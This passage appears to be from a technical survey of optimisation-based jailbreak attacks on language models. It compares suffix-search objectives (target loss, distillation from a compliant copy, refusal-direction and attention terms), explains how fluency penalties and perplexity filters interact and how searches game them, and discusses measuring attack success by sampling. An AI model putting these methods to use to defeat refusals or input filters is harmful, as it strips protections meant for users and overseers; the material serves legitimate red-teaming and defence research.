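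Optimising the judge this directly made it easy to fool. The classifier used in training marked 71% of the prompts as unique and successful, but a larger, independent classifier agreed on only 33%, and on 12% when given the answer without the prompt. The search had found prompts that looked so unsafe that a classifier would mark harmless answers as unsafe too. Wichers and colleagues then hid the prompt from the training classifier, so the attack had to change the answer itself. The independent classifier's figure without the prompt rose to 57%. Geisler and colleagues give HarmBench's judge the original request without the suffix, so the suffix can't make a harmless answer look unsafe in this way.

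Wichers and colleagues also trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning as a baseline, but only 11% to 12% of its prompts succeeded. The prompts were coherent but repetitive, and sampling 400 instead of 200 raised unique successes only from 22 to 24. The comparison does not apply directly to suffix attacks, because any unsafe answer counted as a success and there was no specific request to fulfil. On a version of the model with extra safety training, both the method that hid the prompt and the reinforcement-learning attacker found almost no successful prompts, while 18% of the original method's prompts still succeeded.

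## Can an attack aim at another model's outputs or at internal activations?

Yes, attacks have succeeded with both kinds of objective. An attack can search for a prompt that makes a model's outputs match those of a copy that no longer refuses, or for one that weakens the internal signal behind a refusal. Either objective can rank two prompts that the model still refuses, whereas a judge would usually score both at zero. But a model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily give harmful answers. With one suffix optimised against the refusal signal in Llama 2 7B, 91% of answers contained no refusal phrase, but HarmBench's judge counted only 1% as harmful.

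### Imitating a copy that complies

Thompson and Sklar designed FLRT for models that start to comply and then refuse. They fine-tuned a copy of the attacked model on 2,500 harmful answers so that the copy would comply. The copy writes the start of an answer to the request, and the attack searches for a prompt that makes the original model behave like the copy at each token of that text. The copy sees only the request, while the original also sees the adversarial text. This is like distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, except that the attacker changes the prompt instead of the weights.

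The first few tokens keep the ordinary target loss. For the remaining $K$ tokens, there are two options. The first is the cross-entropy between the two models' next-token distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(s) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{v} q(v \mid x, t_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x, s, t_{<i})$$

Here $q$ is the copy's distribution, $p$ is the original's, $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $t_{<i}$ is the part of the copy's text before token $i$. (The paper prints $p$ and $q$ the other way round, but it also equates the loss with a standard distillation loss up to a constant, which is true only in this order.)

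Suppose the copy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its text contains the first. Prompt A makes the original give them 0.6, 0.01 and 0.01, and prompt B makes it give them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The target loss is lower for A (0.51, compared with 0.92 for B) because it depends only on the first token's probability. The distillation loss is lower for B (1.14, compared with 2.56 for A). Under B, the original gives a total probability of only 0.10 to tokens the copy would not use, compared with 0.38 under A.

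The second option compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. Each layer of the model reads a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. The loss is the squared distance between the two models' vectors at layer 20:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}(s) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big\| a_{20}(x, s, t_{<i}) - b_{20}(x, t_{<i}) \big\|^2$$

where $a_{20}$ belongs to the original and $b_{20}$ to the copy. For this version, Thompson and Sklar fine-tuned only the layers up to the fourth. The later layers are identical in both models, so similar vectors at layer 20 should lead to similar outputs.

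They gave three reasons for preferring imitation to a fixed target. First, imitation rewards the search less for forcing exact tokens, which should help the attack generalise. Second, the text comes from a model nearly identical to the attacked one, so the attacked model is more likely to be able to produce it. Third, models are known to learn more from each example through distillation, presumably because a full distribution carries more information than one correct token.

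FLRT succeeded on 96.0% of AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, 93.5% to Llama 3 8B, 95.4% to Phi-3 and 99.4% to Vicuna, with GPT-4o as the judge. The paper lists 56% for GCG on Llama 2. We can't attribute the gap to distillation alone, because FLRT also inserts and deletes tokens, uses longer prompts and adds a fluency term, and earlier papers measured success in different ways. A single prompt optimised for ten requests and three models worked on 88% to 90% of new requests to those models, but on only 3% of requests to Llama 3 8B and 12% to 15% of requests to versions of GPT-4.

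The reference can be the attacked model itself rather than a fine-tuned copy. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a method for auditing models, does this by giving the model a special prompt and a prefilled opening. Its objective combines the distillation loss with the likelihood of the text that this reference generates.

### Imitation demands more than harm

Imitating a compliant model is a stricter goal than giving a harmful answer. Zhu and colleagues point out that their ideal objective takes the logarithm of a sum of probabilities, whereas distillation takes a sum of logarithms. Distillation is therefore overconstrained, in the sense used earlier. Like the average log-likelihood in the previous section, it can reject a prompt that makes harmful answers more likely in total, because it also rewards dividing the probability among those answers as the compliant model does.

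Proper distillation also takes more samples. It averages over several of the copy's answers, and the attack would have to score each one for every candidate prompt. To avoid this, FLRT uses one partial answer per request. It therefore compares the models only on that text, and a prompt that leads to a different harmful answer may score poorly.

### The refusal direction

An attacker who can read a model's activations may not need a second model at all. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted:

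$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one vector for each layer and token position after the instruction. They kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate validation instructions while changing the model's other behaviour little. The refusal direction $\hat r$ is this vector scaled to length one. The product $\hat r^\top h$ is the component of an activation $h$ in that direction.

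Removing the direction from every activation, by replacing $h$ with $h - \hat r \hat r^\top h$, made the models comply with many harmful requests. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. Editing the weights can achieve the same removal. On HarmBench, this edit succeeded 79.2% of the time on Qwen 7B, about the same as GCG. On Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 22.6% of the time with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

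Later work suggests that removing one direction is not always enough to suppress refusal. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) removed between two and seven directions and did better than single-direction removal on all eight models tested. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose from 15% to 88%. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction suppressed refusal in small Qwen3 models, but the 8-billion-parameter version required removing at least three for a success rate above 50%. A loss built on one direction could therefore reach its minimum while the model is still able to refuse.

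### Adding the refusal direction to the loss

A suffix attack can't edit the model as the attacks above do, but it can search for input that produces a similar change. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, got this idea from an odd result. They ran GCG separately on 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2, and 34% of the suffixes worked on their own request. But when they tried each suffix on all 50 requests, the best one worked on 88%. That figure is optimistic because they chose and scored the suffix on the same requests, but even the average suffix worked on more than 34% of them. Huang and colleagues suspected that the widely effective suffixes were switching off refusal in general, and that the usual loss might be a poor guide to doing so.

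Their attack, IRIS, rewards this directly:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -(1-\beta) \log p(y \mid x, s) + \beta \sum_{h} (\hat r^\top h)^2$$

The sum covers the activations of the last input token at every layer. This term applies before the answer begins, unlike Zhou and colleagues' penalty on refusal phrases in the text. The target $y$ is the model's own output when the experimenters remove the refusal direction from its activations.

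On the same 50 requests to Llama 3 8B, IRIS succeeded on 58% and GCG on 2%, as judged by Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. This GCG baseline is unusually weak, since Geisler and colleagues got 35% from GCG on this model and Zhu and colleagues got 16%, though on other requests or with other judges. Still, most of the gain seems to come from the refusal term, because an early version with the usual affirmative target and $\beta = 0.5$ already reached 50%. Using the model's own text as the target raised that to 58%, only four more requests.

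The suffixes also transferred to other models. Huang and colleagues tested each attack's best single suffix from Llama 3 on held-out AdvBench requests. On GPT-4o, GCG's suffix worked on 2% of requests and IRIS's on 22%. Adding the new loss to a genetic search called AutoDAN (a different attack from the AutoDAN that Zhu and colleagues used) raised its success rate on GPT-4o from 56% to 76%.

### Fewer refusals without more harmful answers

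IRIS keeps a target text, but Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, dropped it and optimised only the refusal signal, which gives a clearer test of that signal as an objective. They ran GCG's search for 200 steps on Llama 2 7B to find universal suffixes, then tested them on new requests. Of the five losses they compared, one pushed the projection onto the refusal direction below zero at a single layer and token position. The other four drove it towards zero at that same layer and position, at all positions in one layer, at one position in all layers, or at all positions in all layers.

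In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, Akar (2026) started from an edit known to work, which subtracts the refusal direction from a model's activations at the fixed template tokens between the request and the answer. Akar recorded the resulting activations at four layers, then searched for a 20-token suffix that would reproduce them, using a squared distance like FLRT's. The test used 22 harmful requests, each from a different category.

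The table gives percentages. The last column is the third column divided by the second, which estimates the share of answers without refusal phrases that were harmful.

| | No refusal phrase | Harmful (HarmBench judge) | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | | | |
| No suffix | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG suffix | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffix, loss at one point | 84 | 4 | 5 |
| Suffix, loss everywhere | 91 | 1 | 1 |
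| Direction removed by editing | 98 | 62 | 63 |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | |
| GCG suffix | 36 | 14 | 37 |
| Suffix matching edited activations | 91 | 27 | 30 |
| Activations edited directly | 82 | 50 | 61 |

The activation losses were good at removing refusal phrases but didn't make the resulting answers much more harmful. On Gemma 2, Akar's loss raised the number of answers without refusal phrases from 8 to 20 and the number of harmful answers from 3 to 6, so the harmful share of answers without refusal phrases, if anything, fell. Two variants that matched only the angle between the activations and the refusal direction removed the phrases from every answer, but 4.5% and 22.7% of the answers were harmful.

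Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing the refusal direction everywhere works better than suppressing it at one point. That ranking depends on the phrase check, which passes 39% of Llama 2's answers even without a suffix, when none are harmful. The one-point loss scores slightly higher under HarmBench's judge, but both rates are too low to rank the losses with confidence. The search was also short, at 200 steps, and ordinary GCG produced no harmful answers in that time. More steps might help, but the loss would still not distinguish a harmful answer from useless text that avoids refusing.

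Akar applied the same method to a harmless behaviour, answering in German. Editing Gemma 2's activations directly made it answer in German 90% of the time, and suffixes that imitated the edit did so 87% of the time. In runs that tracked the loss for universal suffixes, the loss fell about as much for refusal as for German, which suggests that the search could match the activations about equally well in both cases. Moving towards "German" largely determines whether an answer counts as a success, but a model moved away from "refusal" could still respond in many ways. Akar also notes that a suffix can match the target activations closely and still fail to get a harmful answer.

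This may explain why Huang and colleagues did so much better than Cakar and colleagues. Their target text steers the search towards a particular answer, and the refusal term makes that answer easier to reach. They tried removing the target text by setting $\beta$ to 1, but got their best results at 0.75. The two studies also differ in models, steps and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, activations seem to work better as an addition to a target than as a replacement for one.

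### Does moving away from refusal help a suffix transfer?

The strongest statistical evidence that it does comes from Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on the other requests. For each pair of request and suffix, they measured how far the suffix moved the model's activation away from refusal:

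$$\Delta = \langle a_{\text{request}}, r \rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, r \rangle$$

They call this the suffix push. When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were between 3.6 times (Llama 3.2 1B) and 35 times (Llama 2 7B) higher. The push remained a strong predictor after they controlled for how strongly the request itself pointed towards refusal and how far the suffix moved activations in other directions. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests predicted transfer only weakly.

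A good predictor doesn't have to be a good objective, however. Ball and colleagues added the push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 1B and tested 40,000 request-suffix pairs at each of six weights. The best weight raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and two of the six lowered it to about 1%. Rewarding movement in other directions raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at the best weight and lowered it to 0.1% at the largest. In ordinary GCG suffixes, a large push may be partly a side effect of whatever makes the suffix work, so a search that optimises the push directly can find suffixes that have a large push but lack what made the ordinary ones work.

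These gains are far smaller than IRIS's, and the experiments differ. Ball and colleagues measured the push at one layer of a small model and averaged over all the suffixes, including the many weak ones. IRIS suppressed the signal at every layer and used a better target.

Transfer to other models is also inconsistent. Akar trained a universal suffix on Gemma 2 2B, and it got harmful answers to 45% of the training requests. The same suffix got none from Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family.

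### Searching with a probe

Using activations can also reduce the compute a search needs. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 10,000 prompts to predict whether a prompt belonged to a set of refusable requests. Probes on layers in the first half of each of three models were over 99% accurate.

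They then put the probes into the genetic version of AutoDAN. This attack starts from a handwritten jailbreak, replaces words with synonyms and keeps the variants that score best. Normally the score is the model's probability of starting with an affirmative response, which requires running the whole model. With a probe, the attack runs only the layers up to the probe and uses the predicted chance of refusal as the score. It still generates full answers for the top candidates and stops when a judge finds one harmful.

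On Qwen 3.6 27B, ordinary AutoDAN succeeded on 89% of 100 requests and took 17.4 seconds per round. Probes at intermediate layers succeeded on 79% to 82% and cut the time per round by 60% to 72%, though the whole attack may not be faster. A probe at the first layer was even faster per round but succeeded on only about 30%.

Collu and colleagues also reversed the probe, so that the search favoured prompts the probe predicted the model would refuse. This made almost no difference on the two smaller models they tested, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3Guard 4B. Success rates stayed between 89% and 99%, within seven points of the matching normal runs, with some higher and some lower. The probe can't have contributed much to the success on these models. Random synonym changes, with a judge to detect the first success, were apparently enough.

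They did not run the reversed test on the 27-billion-parameter model, where the probe seems to matter more. The evidence there is the large difference between the first and tenth layers. Probes were about equally accurate at most layers, so their accuracy on ordinary prompts did not predict which one would guide a search well.

### Attention to the suffix

Other losses target attention, the mechanism a model uses to bring information from earlier tokens into later ones. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* traced how GCG suffixes influence the template tokens just before the answer. Blocking attention from these tokens to the suffix almost always made successful attacks fail, and most failed even when the answer already had an affirmative opening. Copying the attention output at these tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks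 succeed.

The experimenters then measured how much of the attention output at the last template token came from the suffix. Suffixes with a larger share tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the best layer of Gemma 2 2B. The relationship held even in a sample where every answer was a refusal. This is good evidence for the main advantage of internal objectives, which is that they can separate stronger suffixes from weaker ones when the outputs all look like failures. But it also means a suffix can have a large share and still get a refusal.

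To use this in an attack, the experimenters modified GCG's usual loss to also reward attention from the template tokens to the suffix. They optimised each suffix on one request and measured the share of other requests it worked on. The average share rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 2B, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The attention reward required no extra compute. It doesn't specify what the model should answer, so the attack still needs the affirmative target.

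*AttnGCG* (2024) had already added an attention term to GCG, on the idea that a suffix works better when it draws the model's attention away from the harmful request. It reported better results on the attacked models and in transfer to others, but the transfer gains held mainly for models released before late January 2024. The paper describes transfer to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as unsatisfactory.

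## What does a fluency or perplexity term cost an attack?

A fluency term can eliminate most of GCG's successes, but attacks that build readable text from the start lose far fewer. Unlike the objectives discussed so far, which concern the model's answer or internal state, a fluency term applies to the prompt itself. Attackers usually add it because a filter might otherwise stop the prompt before the model answers. In one test on Vicuna 7B with a filter that blocked unnatural text, GCG succeeded on none of the test requests and GCG with a fluency penalty succeeded on 21%. AutoDAN, which writes its suffix from left to right like ordinary text, succeeded on 88%.

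### Why an unconstrained search produces gibberish

The target loss takes no account of how the suffix reads. The usual measure of that is perplexity, the exponential of the average per-token loss of a text:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A mean loss of 3.5 gives a perplexity of about 33, which is equivalent to a choice among 33 equally likely tokens at every position. That implies about $33^{20}$, or $10^{30}$, ordinary-looking suffixes of 20 tokens, out of roughly $10^{96}$ possible ones. A search that ignores readability will therefore practically never end on an ordinary-looking suffix.

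*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that swapping single tokens makes it even harder to keep the text fluent, since a change early in a sentence can spoil everything after it. Some positions also allow almost no choice of token. Many words can follow "by", but after "by inject" the only natural continuation is "ing", and a search that picks anything else to lower the target loss breaks the sentence.

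### How perplexity filters respond

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated about 1,400 GCG prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% were above 1,000, and all were above 200 once they excluded prompts that still contained the search's placeholder suffix. However, some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they collected had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. These were often very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Even a single typo can raise perplexity above 1,000. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

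Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, because GCG prompts are long and the ordinary prompts that a perplexity filter would wrongly flag are mostly short. It detected 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like normal text.

A filter that averages over the whole prompt can also miss a short, high-perplexity suffix after a long stretch of ordinary text. Suppose 180 ordinary tokens with a mean loss of 2.5 come before a 20-token suffix with a mean loss of 9. The overall mean is 3.15 and the perplexity only 23, although the suffix alone has a perplexity of about 8,100. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, therefore also tested a windowed filter, which checks ten tokens at a time. They set each filter's threshold at the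 highest value among AdvBench's plain requests. Both filters stopped practically every GCG prompt on five models. On average, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 9%, which would be too many to simply reject.

### Penalties, limits and proposals

An attacker who knows about the filter can require fluency in three ways. A penalty adds the prompt's mean token loss to the objective:

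$$\mathcal{L}(s) + \lambda \log \text{PPL}(x, s)$$

A hard limit instead rejects every candidate whose perplexity exceeds a threshold and ranks the rest by the attack objective alone. The last option leaves the objective unchanged and draws candidate tokens from a language model, so most of them already fit the text.

A search with a fluency penalty can select a different prompt from one with a perplexity limit. Suppose prompt A has a target loss of 0.5 and a mean token loss of 7 (perplexity 1,097), while prompt B has a target loss of 2.0 and a mean token loss of 3.5 (perplexity 33). With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalised loss is 1.9 for A and 2.7 for B, so the search keeps A, which a filter with a perplexity threshold of 1,000 would block. With $\lambda = 1$, it keeps B. But a weight that large also favours lowering the perplexity further, say from 33 to 20, which doesn't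 help against this filter and may weaken the attack. An attacker who knows the threshold can instead set the limit there, which requires only as much fluency as the filter does.

Jain and colleagues tried the penalty with GCG. At a weight of 0.1, 20-token suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and their attack success rate averaged 32%. Without the penalty, GCG succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% to Guanaco, another open chat model. Ten-token suffixes with the same penalty had a success rate of 52%. Jain and colleagues attributed the drop to the search, which could not satisfy both terms at once, and left open whether stronger optimisers could do so.

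One reason for the difficulty is that the penalty enters GCG too late. GCG first shortlists tokens by the gradient of the target loss, and few of those are readable, so the exact scoring has little to choose from. AutoDAN (the attack that Zhu and colleagues later combined with AdvPrefix, not the genetic search of the same name) uses fluency in both steps. It adds one token at a time to the end of the suffix, and scores each candidate $v$ by

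$$w \log p(y^\star \mid x, s, v) + \log p(v \mid x, s)$$

with $w = 100$ by default. This combines proposals with a penalty, and the balance adjusts itself to the position. If two tokens differ by 0.1 in log-probability, a difference of 0.001 in target loss can decide between them. If "ing" is ahead of every alternative by 8, an alternative has to lower the target loss by 0.08 to win.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, a gradient-free attack that relies on its proposals alone for fluency. It keeps $k$ partial suffixes, samples $k$ next tokens for each from the attacked model, scores all $k^2$ extensions by the likelihood of the affirmative target and keeps the best $k$. The $k$ tokens sampled for each suffix must all be different, so where only one token is natural, most of the proposals will be unnatural.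 The search can then keep an unnatural token if it makes the target likelier, which may be why a perplexity filter still blocks some of BEAST's successful attacks. On Vicuna, its success rate was 89% after one minute and 96% after two, but 70% in both cases with the filter.

*COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mixes the approaches. It states the problem as conditions that a prompt must meet, one for attack success and one for fluency. To search, it turns these conditions into terms of a single loss over continuous token weights, so the fluency term acts as a penalty. It then uses a language model to guide the conversion of the weights into text. FLRT, the attack by Thompson and Sklar that imitates a compliant copy of the model, combines a penalty with token proposals like BEAST's, but it can insert the proposed tokens anywhere in the prompt, not only at the end.

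### The price on an easy and a hard model

The AutoDAN experiments are the most useful comparison because all the attacks ran in one framework. The Vicuna suffixes were trained on 25 requests and the Llama 2 suffixes on one. For both models, the success rates are percentages of 25 new requests. The filter blocks anything with a perplexity above 884, which also blocks 10% of ordinary user prompts.

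| | Suffix perplexity | Success, no filter | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna 7B** | | | |
| GCG | 287,884 | 96 | 0 |
| GCG with penalty | 1,143 | 87 | 21 |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88 | 88 |
| **Llama 2 7B** | | | |
| GCG | 338,283 | 12 | not reported |
| GCG with penalty | 16,693 | 0 | not reported |
| AutoDAN, $w = 100$ | 225 | 11 | not reported |
| AutoDAN, $w = 150$ | 769 | 35 | not reported |

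Fluency lowers AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna to eight percentage points below GCG's. Real prompts have a median perplexity of 126, and AutoDAN's suffixes are more predictable than most of them, so a perplexity filter with a stricter threshold would not help much. To push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter would have to flag over 90% of ordinary prompts.

On Llama 2, giving the target more weight in AutoDAN tripled the success rate but also more than tripled the perplexity. At the higher weight, the mean perplexity was 769 with a standard deviation of 576, so many of these suffixes would probably fail the same filter. The Llama 2 figures are rough, and the reported spread of GCG's results on its training requests is exactly what one success in three runs would produce.

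The table also shows that a readable suffix can generalise better than gibberish. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 33% of its training requests and AutoDAN with the higher weight on 31%, but AutoDAN succeeded much more often on new requests. AutoDAN also transferred better to other models. Its suffixes found on Vicuna alone got past the filters and refusals of GPT-3.5 on 59% of requests and of GPT-4 on 29%, compared with 13% and 0% for GCG. The GPT-4 figure for AutoDAN is probably too high, because it appears to rest on phrase matching. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues labelled a separate set of GPT-4 answers to AutoDAN prompts by hand, they counted 10.5% as successes, whereas phrase matching had counted 23.5%.

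A fluent attack can have a low success rate because of its target string rather than its fluency requirement. AutoDAN, for example, did far better on Llama 3 when it used AdvPrefix's response openings as targets.

### How a search games the penalty

Perplexity is a proxy for fluency, and a strong search exploits it as readily as it exploits the target loss. Thompson and Sklar found that their penalty lowered the measured perplexity, but often without producing text a person would call fluent. One of their nonsensical prompts had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama 2.

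Repeating a token is one way to lower perplexity. Once a token has appeared several times in a row, a language model assigns a high probability to its appearing again, so each further copy lowers the average loss. The search also found strings that were unlike any normal text but happened to have low perplexity under the attacked model.

Thompson and Sklar average the penalty over several models to avoid favoring nonsense strings that happen to have a low loss under one model. Suppose a nonsense prompt has a mean token loss of 2.9 under Llama 2 but 7 under another model, while a sensible prompt has 3.5 under both. With Llama 2 alone, the nonsense prompt gets the lower penalty. With both models, the averages are 4.95 and 3.5, so the sensible prompt does. To get a low penalty with nonsense, the search would have to find a string with a low loss under all the models at once, which is much harder.

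Against repetition, they add

$$\frac{C}{M} \sum_{v} (n_v - 1)^{1.5}$$

where $n_v$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs in the prompt, the sum covers the tokens that do occur, and $M$ is the prompt's length. Because of the exponent, each copy costs more than the last. Leaving out the factor $C/M$, the second occurrence of a token adds 1, the third 1.8 and the tenth 4.4. They usually set $C$ to 1.8 times the weight on the perplexity term, so that a first repetition pays off only if it lowers the summed token loss by more than 1.8. The penalty is crude, since it also punishes a long prompt for using "the" as often as normal English does.

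FLRT's best-known result, a 96% success rate on Llama 2 at a perplexity of 33, used neither remedy, and Thompson and Sklar acknowledge that those prompts repeat tokens frequently. Their universal prompt used both remedies and succeeded almost as often, with a perplexity of 106 to 124 on its three target models. The remedies don't account for all of the increase in perplexity, because this prompt also had to work on many requests and all three models. The universal prompt's result is still the better guide to what FLRT can do against a filter that checks for repetition.

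Even with a fluency term, the text may be fluent only in parts. Long prompts that started as random tokens became stretches of English, French and Japanese, each plausible by itself. Starting from an empty prompt or from human writing avoided this.

### Comparing attacks at equal fluency and equal compute

In Thompson and Sklar's comparison of published results for Llama 2, fluency doesn't appear to lower an attack's success rate, but the results aren't directly comparable. COLD-Attack and FLRT both had higher success rates than GCG, whose perplexity was above 100,000. COLD-Attack succeeded 67% of the time at a perplexity of 27. The studies differ in method and scoring, and their perplexities don't all cover the same text. FLRT's figure is for the whole user message, while AutoDAN's is for the suffix alone. BEAST's 12% success rate comes from a test with a limit of two minutes per prompt.

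Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tried to put attacks on an equal footing. A threat model specifies what an attacker can do. Theirs sets a hard limit on the prompt's perplexity and counts the attack's total computation in floating-point operations. Perplexity under a large language model would be a poor yardstick, they argue, because its values are not comparable between models and nobody can easily see why a text scored as it did. They used an N-gram model instead, which predicts each token from the few before it by counting how often they occur together in a trillion tokens of text. With pairs of tokens, the estimate is essentially

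$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{count}(ab)}{\text{count}(a)}$$

If $b$ follows $a$ in 2% of cases, the pair adds 3.9 to the loss, whichever model is under attack. When a prompt exceeds the limit, an evaluator can look up which pairs caused it.

Boreiko and colleagues then adapted popular attacks to respect the limit, and found lower success rates on safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported. Attacks based on discrete search still clearly outperformed those in which a language model writes the prompt, even though a fluency limit might be expected to favour prompts that are fluent anyway. The successful prompts tended to use token pairs that the limit allowed but that are rare in real text, or common only in particular places such as Reddit posts or code. A limit on adjacent pairs is also lenient, since a prompt can consist of common pairs and still make no sense. The results therefore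 apply to an attacker who only has to avoid glaring gibberish rather than write good English.

### Filters and fluent attacks since 2025

More recent measurements also show that perplexity filters stop little besides gibberish. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes a low-compute search for universal suffixes whose median perplexity was 23, compared with 29,885 for the three GCG suffixes it tested. Perplexity filters made GCG's success rate collapse but missed the new suffixes. This advantage disappeared against a filter that judged the meaning of the model's output, as expected, because a fluent prompt doesn't disguise a harmful answer.

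*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found the same split for a different threat, where an attacker hides instructions in an email that Gemini reads. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against a search that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produces readable text. A filter's effectiveness also depends on how it measures perplexity. *LatentBreak* (2025) distinguishes detectors that average perplexity over the prompt from those that use a sliding window, and notes that some models are worse than others at detecting a local rise in perplexity.

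Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a trace that fluent attacks may leave even when their overall perplexity is normal. They track entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token. High entropy gives an attacker many plausible tokens to choose from, so a search that has to stay fluent benefits from text that keeps the model undecided. Their detector standardises each token's entropy $z_t$ against the developer's own fixed instructions and keeps a running total, which in its textbook form is

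$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The detector raises an alarm when its running total passes a threshold. Suppose it subtracts $k = 0.5$ at each token and the threshold is 5 (illustrative values). A single spike of 3 followed by average tokens lifts the total to 2.5, which falls back to zero within five tokens. A steady excess of 1 adds 0.5 per token and sets off the alarm at the eleventh token. An attacker could also add this total to the objective, as earlier attackers did with perplexity.

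### Which attacker does a success rate describe?

A fluency term changes the attacker that an evaluation models. Without one, the attacker can send any string, which is realistic for a service with no input filter. Jain and colleagues note that people don't normally check the inputs to a language model, so an attack gains little from looking natural to a human. With a fluency term, the attacker expects a filter of a certain kind and strictness. Equal success rates of 35% for a fluent attack and GCG therefore don't indicate equal robustness, even on the same model with the same judge.

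An evaluator can underestimate a system's vulnerability by using an attack without a fluency term against a filtered model, or an attack with one against an unfiltered model. An evaluator who ran only GCG against the filtered Vicuna would report a success rate of zero, although AutoDAN succeeds 88% of the time. An evaluator who ran only the penalised GCG against Llama 2 with no filter would also report zero, although plain GCG succeeds on 12% of new requests. For readers to interpret a fluent attack's success rate, a report needs to give the perplexity limit, the model that measured perplexity, the text it was measured on and the share of ordinary prompts that the same limit would block.

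## Should success be measured on the most likely answer or on many sampled ones?

Sampling many answers is the better way to measure success whenever someone can ask a model the same thing more than once. Suppose each sampled answer to an attacked prompt is harmful with probability 0.02 and the greedy answer is harmless. HarmBench scores only the greedy answer, so it counts the attack as a failure, but someone who samples 50 answers has a 64% chance of getting at least one that is harmful ($1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$).

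### Three quantities that can disagree

An evaluator can measure the harm of the greedy answer, the expected harm of a sampled answer, or the harm of the worst of $n$ sampled answers. If the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and a sampled answer is harmful with probability $p$, the expected harm is $p$, and the chance that at least one of $n$ answers is harmful is $1-(1-p)^n$. Knowing whether the greedy answer is harmful is not enough to determine $p$.

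Greedy decoding may not find the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts with "I" 60% of the time and "Here" 40% of the time, and "I" has two equally likely continuations while "Here" has one. Greedy decoding starts with "I" and produces an answer with a probability of 30%, although the "Here" answer has a probability of 40%.

On a benchmark of $N$ requests, where request $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected success rate with $n$ samples is

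$$\text{ASR}@n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big]$$

The better measure depends on how the risk is spread across requests. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to each request, while another always complies with 2 requests in 100 and never with the rest. With one sample per request, both have a success rate of 2%. With 50 samples per request, the first reaches 64% and the second stays at 2%.

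The measured success rate depends on the number of sampled answers, and replacing the greedy answer with one random answer changes it little. Across all their experiments, Beyer and colleagues found average success rates of 16.4% for greedy answers and 14.1% for single samples, a difference that was not statistically significant.

An evaluator who has stored $M$ answers to a request, $k$ of them harmful, can compute the success rate for any smaller $n$ without new sampling. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses the exact formula

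$$1 - \binom{M-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{M}{n}$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $n$ stored answers includes a harmful one. With 2 harmful answers out of 100, it gives 19% for $n = 10$. The result describes an attacker's chances only if the answers come from attempts that really differ. Sending the same prompt repeatedly to a model that decodes greedily is just one attempt.

### What repeated sampling finds behind a refusal

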